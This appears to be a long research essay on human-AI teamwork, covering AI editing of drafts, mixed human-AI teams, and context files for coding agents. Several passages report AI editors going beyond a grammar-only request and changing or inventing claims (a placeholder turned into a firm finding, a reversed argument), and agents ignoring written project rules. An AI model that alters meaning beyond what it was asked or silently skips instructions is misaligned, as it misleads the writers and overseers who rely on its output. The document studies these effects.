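Suppose Lena and Omar are writing a report for a city council about a year of free buses. Halfway through her section, Lena types "free buses prob got ppl out of cars, numbers??" and goes home. Omar can tell from the spelling that this is a placeholder, and he remembers that she is waiting for traffic counts. He adds a comment asking whether the counts have arrived rather than rewriting the sentence, because it is her section and she might take a rewrite as criticism. In his own section, he explains the jargon, since councillors aren't transport planners, and matches the dry tone of Lena's introduction.

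Nobody told Omar which sentences were tentative, whose paragraphs he could change, who would read the report, how it should sound, or how to question a claim without offending anyone.

Now suppose Lena asks an AI to tidy up the draft before she leaves, and it turns the placeholder into "Free bus travel significantly reduced car use." Omar assumes the counts have arrived and puts the finding in the summary. The report now makes a claim that neither of them intended. Omar could have judged from Lena's spelling mistakes how far to trust the sentence, but the AI corrected them.

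Omar's caution about her section is typical. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2025) cites earlier research showing that co-authors treat parts of a shared text as their own territory and that an edit can come across as criticism. An AI that ignores these habits may damage the text, or it may leave the text in good shape but change what the writers get from working together.

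### When a correction changes the claim

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to Lena's. The researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021 and then revised after comments from an expert. They gave the same drafts and comments to three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When told to edit only the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It still concluded that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed.

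The models also replaced far more of the students' words than the students did when revising. On a scale where 0 means both versions use the same words in the same proportions, most of the students' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which distorted the meaning least of the three models, averaged 0.476 when asked to improve the essay generally.

These figures don't show how often an edit reverses a claim. The researchers chose the striking examples, and their overall measure of meaning probably also responds to changes in style. Some of the expert's comments were about content, so the models' edits beyond grammar were partly justified.

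Newer models have a similar tendency. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 personal stories and tracked 13 features of style. All three models shifted each feature in the same direction. Asking them to preserve the writer's voice made the changes smaller but mostly didn't alter their direction. It did more to stop the models from adding flourishes than to stop them from removing contractions and the word "I".

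An AI edit can also keep a writer's argument but lose their relationship with the reader. In an example from *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026), a student writing in a second language asked readers a direct question about smoking. GPT-4o turned it into a phrase beginning "The question of whether". The edit kept the student's case for a ban but removed the direct address to readers.

Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, found that people tend to make self-contained edits that preserve the meaning, while models often scatter several edits through a text and change what it means. They trained a model to suggest edits one sentence at a time, so the writer could accept or reject each one. Over several rounds, this made arguments almost as appropriate for a discussion as complete rewriting did.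 With such a tool, Lena would at least have seen the new claim as a separate suggestion.

### Guessing what the writer meant, or asking

Models can try to infer a writer's intention from the draft. *MindCopilot* (2026) tested this on 60 human-written articles and found that the models' suggestions were more acceptable later in an article than near its beginning. A record of earlier exchanges with the writer also helped more later on. Their guesses are therefore worst when there is little text, which is probably also when a draft contains the most placeholders.

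Alternatively, the AI can ask the writer. The writing agent in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) can do this with multiple-choice questions, open questions and sliders. *CoWriter* (2026) describes a system whose instructions let the user decide the text's direction, its stance and what to include. But they also tell the model to make small corrections without asking, and to state its assumption briefly when a request is unclear.

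Under those rules, the AI could have polished Lena's sentence and added "assuming the traffic counts support this", which would have been enough to warn her. But it would first have had to recognise that the sentence depended on an assumption. In tests of whether models take the initiative, noticing was also their weak point. And an agent that had read only the draft couldn't have known about the traffic counts, which Omar remembered from a conversation.

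### Strangers making advertisements

The studies of editing compare texts but don't show how people work with an AI partner. Harang Ju and Sinan Aral examined both in *Collaborating with AI Agents*. In October 2024, they randomly assigned people in the United States to make advertisements with another person or with an AI. The analysis covers 2,234 participants in 493 human pairs and 1,258 teams of one person and an AI. Each team had 40 minutes to advertise a think tank's annual report, and participants could win $100 prizes for producing many good ads.

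The partners shared a screen with the ad on one side and a chat on the other. They could write the headline and text, choose a stock picture or generate a new one, and see each other's changes immediately. The AI, which ran on GPT-4o, received the current ad, the chat and a record of its own actions every ten seconds, then either acted or waited. It could do everything a person could except submit an ad.

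A smaller OpenAI model then sorted the chat messages into six categories. Ju and Aral counted messages as task-oriented if they were about the ad's content or how to do the work, and as interpersonal if they were social or emotional. Asking for a picture of someone at a desk would be task-oriented, while "No worries, take your time" would be interpersonal.

The teams made 11,024 ads, and 1,168 other people rated the ads' text and images from 1 to 7. The researchers also ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times.

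| Measure | With an AI partner, compared with a human one |
|---|---|
| Messages each person sent | 56% more |
| Task-oriented share of messages | 24% higher |
| Interpersonal share of messages | 19% lower |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Ads per person | 50% more |
| Ads per team | 24% fewer |
| Text quality | 0.32 points higher |
| Image quality | 0.14 points lower |
| Clicks per appearance on X | No reliable difference |

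Pairs of people made 7.6 ads on average, while a person and an AI made 5.8, so the AI did not fully replace a second person's output. Even this comparison may favour the AI, because both members of a human pair had to confirm each ad before submitting it, while a person with an AI partner could presumably decide alone. Nobody worked without a partner, so the experiment can't show how many ads people would have made on their own.

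Some of the AI's advantage in text scores may come from leaving fewer boxes empty rather than from better writing. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and human pairs were 15 to 17 percentage points less likely to fill in each part of it. Ads made with an AI also had more similar text, so a client choosing from many of them would have had less variety.

The results on X are compatible with ads made with an AI getting anywhere from about 6% fewer clicks to 4% more. Ads with better text got more clicks, and Ju and Aral estimate that the AI teams' advantage in text raised their click rate by about 1%, which is only one or two extra clicks for every 100,000 times an ad appeared.

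### Did less social talk hurt the work?

Ju and Aral argue that people don't have to maintain a social relationship with an AI partner, so they can focus on the task and hand over work without worrying about fairness. The AI wrote 58% of the text in human-AI teams, while each partner in a human pair necessarily wrote 50% on average.

But people seem to have kept up their social talk. Someone who sends 56% more messages, with an interpersonal share that is 19% lower, sends about 26% more interpersonal messages (1.56 × 0.81 = 1.26). This estimate is rough because it combines averages, but it suggests that people added talk about the task without cutting back on social talk.

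The AI's instructions may explain some of this. It was told to pose as a human, ask questions, keep its partner engaged and get confirmation before every action, so people had many messages to answer. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) adds that each AI partner had a randomly assigned personality, so some were disagreeable by design. Although the AI posed as a human, 94.5% of people paired with it correctly identified it afterwards. In the human pairs, only 57.4% were confident that their partner was human, and some of the others may have been less friendly than they would have been to a colleague they knew.

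The labels are also imperfect because the model classified each message without the surrounding conversation. "Sounds good" might be a pleasantry or an agreement to use a particular headline. Some messages labeled interpersonal were probably backchannels that helped the partners coordinate.

Human pairs who talked more socially also produced more. A person whose share of interpersonal messages was ten percentage points higher typically submitted 0.4 more ads. With an AI partner, the same difference was associated with a text rating about 0.04 points lower and with 0.06 fewer ads, which is effectively none, although the paper describes these teams as less productive. These correlations don't show that social talk helps human pairs and harms human-AI teams, because a pair that works well has time to joke, and a complaint about an AI that keeps misunderstanding counts as an emotional message.

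The changes during the session are better evidence of tacit coordination. In human pairs, the share of messages about the task fell from 47% near the beginning to 37% near the end, while editing rose from 69 to 83 edits a minute. We would expect this if partners had begun to anticipate each other, though some may just have got bored. With an AI partner, the share stayed at about 56%. The AI had to ask before every action, so these teams had little chance to stop discussing the work.

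So there is no clear sign that a smaller share of social talk hurt the ads. But the participants were strangers who had 40 minutes together and no reason to expect another project. They had little use for a good relationship, unlike Lena and Omar, who will need each other's help again next month.

### Whom writers ask for help

Writers choose between people and AI partly by weighing the drawbacks of asking each for help. In *Social Dynamics of AI Support in Creative Writing* (Gero, Long and Chilton, 2023), 20 creative writers described in 2022 how they sought help. Six used SudoWrite, an early AI writing tool, and the others considered imaginary tools, so many of the opinions about AI were predictions.

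The writers felt that asking a friend to read a draft was an imposition. One was comfortable asking only if she could return the favour. A computer would be available at midnight, and they could ask it questions that seemed too trivial for a person. One thought she would feel less self-conscious with a computer because she wouldn't be hoping for a relationship with it. Writers who use AI avoid that embarrassment, but they also lose the exchange of favours and the chance that a reader might become a friend.

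They also chose readers for what those readers knew. One writer sent stories to her brother for another Indian perspective, but sent those about girlhood to a friend who wrote on the same subject. Good readers could also tell whether a writer wanted criticism or reassurance. One participant said that people often want validation but ask for feedback. Several writers doubted that a computer could understand their intentions, since it would have only what they had written. Human readers had trouble with this too, and writers sometimes had to explain what they were trying to do.

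Convenience can lead writers to choose AI over human help. In *Inspo* (Huang, Gautam and colleagues, 2023), eight creative writers used a text editor that let them ask either an AI or paid online workers for suggestions. Over a week, they turned to the workers less and less, because the AI was faster and more consistent. The workers were strangers, though, so the study doesn't show whether writers would stop asking a brother or a friend as easily.

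People can be satisfied with a text that doesn't sound like them. In another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use an AI. Those who had it write much of their essay rated the result as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without an AI rated theirs, but they were just as satisfied. Their essays were also 69% more likely to take no side. But they had chosen to rely on the AI, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

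Readers don't necessarily notice when a writer starts using AI. One novelist in Gero and colleagues' study said her test readers never realised that she had started using SudoWrite, and some praised phrases it had written. In such a case, the loss affects the writer rather than the text. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in earlier research, where the amount of AI help affected writing quality, people's effort and their sense that the text was theirs.

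### Sharing a document with AI agents

When several people use AI in one document, they also have to decide who controls the AI. Lehmann and colleagues gave 30 people in 14 groups, mostly university staff and students, a shared editor for a week. Participants could create AI agents, such as a reviewer or a grammar checker, and anyone in the group could change or use them. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and replied in comments. A person had to approve every change to the text, because the designers had drawn on research about people taking edits as criticism and did not let the agents edit directly.

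The groups soon developed their own rules. They treated an agent's profile, which described its role and skills, as the property of the person who had written it. In the groups with complete records, people updated profiles 11 times, but only one of those updates changed another person's agent. One participant said of a partner, "I considered his agents to be him." But people were free to use a colleague's agent, and anyone could accept or reject its suggestions.

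People preferred to use an agent on a particular passage. When agents worked through a whole document, they left 376 comments, and people accepted only 16 of the suggestions in them. Participants complained about the number and length of the comments, so the low acceptance rate may partly reflect fatigue rather than bad advice. Several also disliked the idea of an agent working while they were away. But one group set an agent to run only when everyone was offline, which avoided interruptions and gave one member a useful summary when they returned.

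Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the groups treated the agents as tools rather than as members. That conclusion depends somewhat on the software, since an agent that can only comment has little chance to act as a co-author. The agents still affected the human partnerships. One person felt they were interacting more with the agents than with their partner, even though the two were on a video call. Another created a "praiser" agent for encouragement while their partner was absent.

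The groups' rules left open who should check a suggestion that one person requests from an agent and another accepts. People accepted 136 suggestions that an agent had made at someone's request, and in 48 cases the person who accepted the suggestion had not requested it. They accepted it about an hour after it appeared, on average, compared with two minutes for people who had requested the suggestion themselves. If Lena asks an agent to improve a sentence and Omar approves the result an hour later, each may assume that the other has checked it.

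## How much of the loss comes from the AI, and how much from the studies?

When a team with an AI does worse than a team of people, the AI's behaviour is only one possible cause. People may also act differently because they believe a teammate is an AI, or the two teams may differ in some other way, such as skill or the number of people.

Suppose a researcher forms teams of two people and a third member, tells each team whether the third member is a person or an AI, and sometimes lies. The team scores in this table are invented.

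| Third member | Researcher says it is a person | Researcher says it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 100 | 94 |
| An AI | 85 | 80 |

An ordinary comparison uses only the 100 and the 80, so the whole 20-point loss appears to come from the AI. In this example, the AI's behaviour accounts for 14 or 15 of those points and the belief for the other 5 or 6. A better model could recover the points lost to behaviour, but it may not recover the rest, because people who are wary of any AI may be just as wary of the better one.

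### A person described as a machine

Before testing their real synthetic pilot, Cooke and colleagues ran an experiment comparing the two situations in the top row. They formed 20 drone crews of three strangers and put the pilot, who was always a person, in a separate room. They told the navigator and photographer in ten crews that the pilot was a computer, and in the other ten that the pilot was a person at another site. Each crew flew five missions in one eight-hour session.

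The crews scored almost the same, averaging 256 points when they thought the pilot was a computer and 259 when they didn't. Crews who thought the pilot was a computer gave 696 suggestions, such as telling the pilot to slow down over a target, and the others gave 511. Cooke and colleagues suggest that people felt a greater need to control a machine. But the difference in suggestions was not statistically significant (p = .45), and a few talkative crews could have produced it.

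Opinions of the pilot differed more clearly. People who thought they were working with a computer agreed more strongly that the pilot was a good team member (p = .003) and were more eager to work with the same pilot again (p = .002). They may have expected little from a computer and then found that it understood everything they typed.

The experiment isolates the effect of belief well in principle, but the deception may not have worked. Afterwards, 90% of the participants told that the pilot was a computer said they had at some point suspected it was a person. The researchers consider their question leading, so some participants may have become suspicious only when they read it. If many had doubts during the missions, the experiment underestimates the effect of firmly believing that the pilot is a computer.

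The estimate is also very uncertain because there were only ten crews of each kind. If scores varied as much as in the group's later experiment, the true effect of the description could be as large as roughly 90 points in either direction. That is still less than the 104 points by which crews with an expert human pilot beat crews with the real synthetic one, so belief is unlikely to explain that whole gap.

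Researchers can hold a teammate's behaviour exactly constant by using a program as the teammate. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had three people and a program play a game in which each player received 100 tokens a round and could put some into a shared pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each token in it earned the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to the player who gave it. The researchers introduced the same program to some groups as a person and to others as an AI.

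The label had no detectable effect on how much people gave. The analysis ruled out an average difference of more than 5 tokens, although the researchers chose that limit after planning the study, and the 236 participants came from only about 80 groups. Players saw only their group's total, so they couldn't tell what the supposed AI had contributed. Mutzner and colleagues think this explains the result, and they cite other studies in which people cooperated less with an AI partner than with a human one. When team members have to predict one another's moves, they have to consider who is making them.

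### A person playing an AI in a spacecraft

The 2025 virtual-reality experiment by Qin and colleagues seems to show that belief can do much more harm. Three pilots, each with a different view, steered a spacecraft through a series of rings. One turned it left and right, another tilted it up and down, and the third set its speed. Researchers call such a task embodied because people coordinate through physical actions in a shared space as well as through words.

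Ten teams had three people. In another 12, two people flew with "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. Alice was really an experimenter speaking through a voice changer. The table shows how the teams with Alice differed from the all-human teams.

| Measure | Teams with "Alice" |
|---|---|
| Easy rings passed | No reliable difference |
| Medium and hard rings passed | Fewer |
| Talking | Less often and more briefly |
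| Controller presses by the other two pilots | More |
| Controller presses by the pilot who set the speed | About the same |
| Pupils of the other two pilots | Wider overall |
| Blinking by the other two pilots | More frequent |

Qin and colleagues interpret the wider pupils as a sign of higher arousal, and the blinking as a sign of either lower engagement or greater mental effort. The extra controller presses suggest people were correcting the spacecraft's course more often. The researchers also recorded brain activity, and they write in their discussion that synchrony between the two participants fell in two frequency bands they associate with good teamwork. However, their results show no reliable difference in either band.

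Less talking can't fully explain the lower scores, because the teams with Alice also did worse in trials where nobody could speak (p = .0016). Dislike of Alice can't fully explain them either. The performance gap was clear only in the second and third sessions, but people trusted her more with each of the three sessions, and by the last one they rated her about as helpful as a human in the same role.

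The two kinds of team differed in more than what people believed. Alice was an expert who used a monitor and keyboard, while the human pilots were beginners wearing headsets. Her expertise could have raised the score, but the researchers had also trained her to act consistently, so she may have adapted less to her teammates than a beginner who was learning alongside them. If so, some of the loss came from her behaviour rather than the label.

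The researchers also tested the two kinds of team in separate phases. They excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. Of the 13 excluded all-human teams, eight had technical problems and five had a member who couldn't complete all three sessions. If the remaining all-human teams were unusually committed, the comparison exaggerates the loss.

The drone experiment is the cleaner test of belief, and it found no effect on the score. The spacecraft experiment found a large effect, but it combined belief with other differences, including an altered voice and an expert's way of flying. Belief may matter more in fast physical tasks than in typed ones, but these two experiments can't establish that.

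### An AI that people take for a person

*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* describes the reverse arrangement, in which the AI was real and nobody told the participants about it. The study involved 905 people in 572 groups of three, some of which included one or two AIs instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. Each group had ten minutes to discuss a survival problem, an ethical dilemma about a self-driving car or the plot of a film. Everyone appeared in the chat as Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

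People identified 31% of the AIs, but they also mistook 28% of their human teammates for AIs, so they could hardly tell the difference. In groups with one contrarian AI, psychological safety was 0.67 standard deviations lower than in all-human groups, and discussion quality was 0.86 lower. With one supportive AI, discussion quality was 0.59 higher and psychological safety did not reliably change. The statistical model let these effects vary between tasks, so they may differ across the three tasks.

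This design tests the AI's behaviour largely without the AI label. It shows that an AI can damage a group's discussion even when people think it is human, and that a different AI in the same position can improve it. But a person who objected to everything might do as much damage as a contrarian AI, and no human in the study played that part. The researchers also gave the AIs deliberately contrasting personalities, so we can't tell from the results how much a team would lose with an ordinary assistant. As in the Irvine rescue experiment, the groups with an AI also had fewer human members.

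### Worse than whom?

Whether a human-AI team gains or loses depends on what it is compared with. In an example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people working alone were right 55% of the time, an AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The combination was 14 percentage points better than a person alone and 4 points worse than the AI alone. Neither comparison shows whether replacing a human colleague with the AI would help, because that depends on how often two people working together would be right. The replacement would help if they were right 60% of the time, but hurt if they were right 75% of the time.

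The largest summaries of the evidence use the two comparisons in that example. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the same team's 2024 meta-analysis. The earlier version pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with traditional AI. The update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, and the two versions share almost no studies. All effect sizes here are in standard deviations.

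| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People working alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or the AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the second result from 2024 depended on whether people or the AI were stronger. The combination beat people by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when it was better. People seem to have improved on a weaker AI and hindered a stronger one.

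Choosing the better performer after seeing the results slightly exaggerates the loss. Suppose people and an AI are equally good, and a study measures each with 50 attempts. One will score higher by luck, and its average will typically be about 0.08 standard deviations above the true level, which is too small a difference to explain a loss of 0.35. The 0.35 estimate comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because few studies test the AI alone.

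The loss can also grow without the teamwork getting worse. If a new model raised the AI's accuracy from 73% to 90% and the combination's from 69% to 80%, the loss would grow from 4 points to 10, even though people would be getting much better results.

Neither row compares people working with AI to a human team, so the meta-analysis can't measure how much a team loses when AI replaces a teammate. The Procter & Gamble workshop made that comparison, and one person with AI did about as well as a pair of colleagues.

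### Coordinating worse and producing more

In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed that a group's actual output is its potential output minus what it loses by working together badly. Suppose two people can each pack 10 boxes an hour but lose two by getting in each other's way, so they pack 18. If a robot that can pack 16 replaces one of them, and the new pair loses five boxes through poor coordination, they still pack 21. Output rises by three boxes an hour even though coordination losses also rise by three, so whether the change looks like an improvement depends on which of the two is measured.

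The same arithmetic makes the mixed teams in the Super Mario experiment look worse. Going by solo scores, they had about 9% more potential than the human pairs, but they collected 8% fewer ingredients in the first round, so they achieved about 15% less of their potential than the human pairs did. By the last round, the two kinds of team had equal scores, but the mixed teams still achieved about 8% less of their potential. This assumes that practice would not have changed players' solo scores and that solo scores add up in a team. The second assumption is doubtful when players share a crowded table. Even so, the gap in scores probably understates how much worse the mixed teams coordinated.

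People can give better answers even when their teamwork is poor. In *The Social Blindspot*, each person ranked the items in the survival problem before and after a group discussion. People grouped with another person and a contrarian AI improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. An AI that keeps objecting may be unpleasant to work with but still lead people to correct a mistake. The contrarian AI produced no reliable gain on the other two tasks.

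### What researchers call a team

Many studies of human-AI teams involve very little teamwork. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments from 53 papers. In 34 of them, the "team" was one person and one AI. In the largest group, with 18 experiments, an AI assistant helped a person who could have done the whole task alone. In one of these, the AI suggested what a picture showed, such as a breed of dog, and the person made the final decision. The person doesn't have to anticipate the AI in such a task, and there is no second person whose needs either could notice.

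Hughes and Habli calculate that 25 of the 54 experiments, or 46%, would not count as team research under a strict definition, which requires the AI to have unique abilities and people to see it as a teammate. That definition is too strict for tacit coordination. It would exclude people and AIs playing the football-like video game *Rocket League* together, because they all do the same job, even though they constantly have to predict one another's moves. The 18 experiments in which the AI is an assistant, a third of the total, are a better estimate of how many reveal little about tacit coordination. The review covers only papers that use the term "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it leaves out much of the older research on drone crews and other human-machine teams.

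The word "team" can also mislead people who summarise the research. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers in full to find out what kind of claim each could support. Of the 74 that had looked like direct evidence, 36 turned out not to be, while four others that had not looked like direct evidence turned out to be. One study had endoscopists, doctors who examine the body with a camera, judge videos with an AI's help. Another had doctors and nurses work with an AI in simulated intensive care teams. Both could appear in a review of "clinical human-AI teams", but only the second shows how clinicians coordinate with each other.

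Of 27 papers about one person and an AI, 14 still described their results in the language of teamwork, with terms such as "team performance" or "coordination". Only 20 of the 86 papers made clear who could see what the AI produced. That matters because a suggestion that only one doctor sees can't become common ground for the whole team. Shi and colleagues chose the papers for variety, so these numbers don't show how common each problem is in the field. The papers were also hard to classify, and two coders who had read the same ones agreed on the arrangement of people in only 9 of 16 cases.

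These findings also bear on *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents chose the papers and extracted the results. A model from another company agreed with 90% of a sample of the choices based on titles and abstracts. But when Shi and colleagues had two models sort their 86 papers in four runs, all four runs agreed on 53 papers, and 17 of those shared answers differed from the conclusion reached after a full reading. That task was harder because the models had abstracts for fewer than half of the papers. The agents in *AutoAnalysis* also read the full text of every paper that passed the first stage, so early mistakes are more likely to leave out suitable studies than to let in unsuitable ones.

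### Which way the flaws push the estimate

Only some of the studies' common weaknesses exaggerate the loss. The table shows how each would probably affect an estimate of what an experienced team would lose if a current AI replaced one of its members.

| Feature of the study | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One person with an assistant | Loss looks too small | They have little mutual coordination to lose |
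| Teams of strangers | Loss looks too small | They have no shared habits or knowledge of one another |
| Beginners as the human comparison | Loss looks too small | Experienced colleagues coordinate better |
| A capable person secretly playing the AI | Loss looks too small | A real AI may misunderstand more |
| An older or deliberately limited AI | Loss looks too large | Current models can do more |
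| A practised pair compared with a new mixed pair | Loss looks too large | Any newcomer would disrupt the pair |

How well an AI teammate appears to perform can depend heavily on which humans it is compared with. In the drone crews, the same synthetic pilot looked like a poor substitute for an expert but an adequate one for a novice.

In the Irvine experiment, the teams with an AI had fewer people than the all-human teams. This probably exaggerates the loss for a company that plans to add an AI and keep all its employees, but not for one that plans to replace an employee with an AI. The five-week study of student teams had no all-human teams to compare against, so it can't estimate a loss.

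A short study can overstate or understate the loss. The awkward first minutes count heavily in its results, though the awkwardness may pass, as it seems to have done in the Super Mario game. A short study can also end before a gap appears. In the spacecraft study, the gap became clear only after the first session, perhaps because the all-human teams had begun to benefit from their experience together.

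Many of these studies were short. The groups in *The Social Blindspot*, the Irvine students and the makers of advertisements all had 40 minutes or less, and the drone crews had only a day. Few of these people had worked together before, so most had no shared habits for an AI to take away. Rosa wrote the pause in the payment code three years before Sam needed to ask her about it, so an experiment that replaced her with an AI for an afternoon would probably have found no loss.

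## Can written plans, rules and check-ins replace what was tacit?

Sam wouldn't have had to ask about the pause if Rosa had written one line beside it: "The bank rejects payments that arrive too quickly." A coding agent would then have known as much about the pause as he did. An AI can read whatever a team can write down, and can reread it before every task. If tacit coordination is mostly knowledge that people could have written down but didn't, a team could replace much of it by writing more.

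Some earlier results suggest that stating what was tacit can help. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely broke a simulated group's hidden rule once researchers had told it the rule, and two coding agents did nearly as well as a single agent when each received the other's request. In both experiments, though, the researchers knew exactly what information was missing, whereas a real team has to work out which of its habits a newcomer would need explained.

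Many software teams are already trying this with context files, which agents read before they start. According to the census *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 74.4% of projects with such files have rules about code conventions, 72.6% about building and delivering the software, and 67.3% about how the agent should work.

### Do context files make agents better at the job?

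In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects that had no context files, and on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had supplied one. Each agent attempted every task without a context file and with an AI-written one. The agents also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own files. A task counted as solved if the code passed the tests.

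| Context file | Tasks solved, compared with no file | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, popular projects | 0.5% fewer | 20% higher |
| AI-written, lesser-known projects | 2% fewer | 23% higher |
| Developers' own, lesser-known projects | 2.4% more | About 19% higher |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, though the developers' files did better than the AI-written ones (p = .038). The agents generally followed the instructions. When the file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. Many files included a project overview, but agents with a context file didn't reach the code they had to change any sooner than agents without one.

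Some of that extra cost may be worthwhile. A developer who writes "run the tests before you finish" wants the agent to run them, but the study counted this as a benefit only if it changed the result. The researchers also had an AI write a detailed description of each task, including the expected behaviour, which left less for a context file to add, whereas Sam's colleagues might only have asked him to speed up payments. And code can pass its tests and still be unwelcome, as METR found when maintainers reviewed AI changes blind. The study is therefore better evidence about whether context files help agents write working code than about whether they replace a colleague's knowledge of how the team does things. Gloaguen and colleagues consider the files useful for specifying unusual coding practices.

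Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, did find a speed benefit. They ran OpenAI's Codex on 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without the project's context file. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median amount of text the agent generated fell by 16.6%. The researchers looked through 50 tasks to rule out empty or random changes but did not test whether the code was correct, so the agent may have saved some of the time by doing less.

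*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) examined near misses to find out why context files so rarely help agents complete tasks they would otherwise fail. Two agents attempted up to 17 tasks from three projects and solved about as many without a file as with one. When they narrowly failed, they usually had the facts they needed but made a programming mistake. In one case, the agent built the required optimisation but introduced a bug.

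One warning did help, though. A project's context file mentioned that its full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. This comparison covers only five tasks, and the other agent got no faster. But the warning is the kind of project fact that Rosa knew and that an agent would otherwise learn by waiting more than 20 minutes for the tests to finish.

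The largest reported gain comes from *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), but it probably has little to do with local knowledge. The researchers gave Claude Code seven kinds of rule file on 58 tasks that it solved only some of the time. It solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules and between 56.9% and 63.8% with rules. Expert-chosen rules did no better than rule files drawn at random from other projects. The rules may not have helped much, because in a second experiment the agent solved 60.3% of the same tasks without any. All seven rule files looked good partly because the researchers compared them with the same low baseline.

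### Following the rules, and writing true ones

A colleague who hears a new rule can nod, object or ask about exceptions. As *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out, a context file comes with no confirmation that an agent has followed it, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, extracted instructions from the context files of 268 real projects and had a language model write small programs to check whether the agents' changes complied. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents always followed 54.4% and never followed 37.3%. A team that spot-checks a few rules could easily pick only ones that agents always follow and not notice that they break others. The figures are rough, since half the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes to check, and in a sample of the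 checking programs, only 71% measured what the instruction asked for.

Voria and colleagues advise people to write one concrete behaviour per rule and avoid phrases such as "when appropriate". That is good advice for instructing an agent, but "when appropriate" often accurately describes what a team does. Noor could use the exception about copying Elena only after Jonas had worded it as "unless the bug could delay a release". Someone has to find such wording for every rule of this kind, and people may never have thought about where they draw the line.

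Some rules are wrong from the start. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared context files from 3,346 open-source projects with the projects' code. Descriptions of where to find things were mostly accurate, with real errors in an estimated 2.2%. When moving code made a description out of date, developers often corrected it in the same change. Rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts were less reliable. The code already violated 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day they were written.

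In one example, a rule bans a piece of software from part of the code where it already appears in 107 places. Rules that the existing code breaks often describe a change the team has started but not finished. A human newcomer would ask about the contradiction, while an agent has to choose between following the rule and copying the existing code. Adding "we are phasing this out" to the rule would give the agent the context a colleague already has.

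Written rules also need upkeep. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records 118 failures by AI agents working on a personal collection of documents and scripts. Outdated documentation was the largest category, with 48 failures, although 35 of them were found in a single day of auditing. An AI auditor found about half of the known outdated statements in each run.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five old failures on a newer model, with and without the fixes meant to prevent them. The agent finished four of the tasks. In three of those, the failure did not occur even without the fix, so the fix was no longer needed. In the fourth, the failure came back without its automatic check, and the check stopped it every time. This was one person's system with three runs per condition, but the paper also cites a larger test in which turning instructions into automatic checks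 raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. Rosa could add a test that fails if anyone deletes her pause, which would alert the agent to its mistake even if it had ignored her comment.

### When the plan stays the same and the work moves on

Automatic checks work well for facts that stay true. Suppose a team's plan says "Launch in March", but by February everyone has gathered from meetings that a March launch is hopeless. Nobody corrects the plan because everyone already knows, so an agent that reads it books advertisements for March.

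This team has lost what Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research call coordination continuity, the extent to which collaborators keep a workable basis for depending on one another as the work progresses. They describe a cycle in which people build that basis, act on it, drift apart in how they interpret it, and rebuild it. People can hold different views and still work together, but drift becomes a problem when their next actions no longer fit together.

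One of the paper's cases is a machine-learning research team that the researchers followed from February to June 2026. The team built a shared understanding by agreeing on quarterly objectives and planning work in two-week stretches. Members then acted on those plans separately, some with agents that generated code and analyses. Over time, they came to have slightly different ideas about priorities or what would count as success, while still believing they were pursuing the same objective. They couldn't see this from the written objective, because its wording had not changed. They rebuilt a common understanding at weekly meetings and fortnightly reviews.

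The agents produced more than any one person could follow, which made the drift harder to manage. The team's slides recorded decisions but rarely the reasons for them, so somebody who had missed a meeting usually had to ask a colleague, and nobody wrote down the answer for the next person or for an agent.

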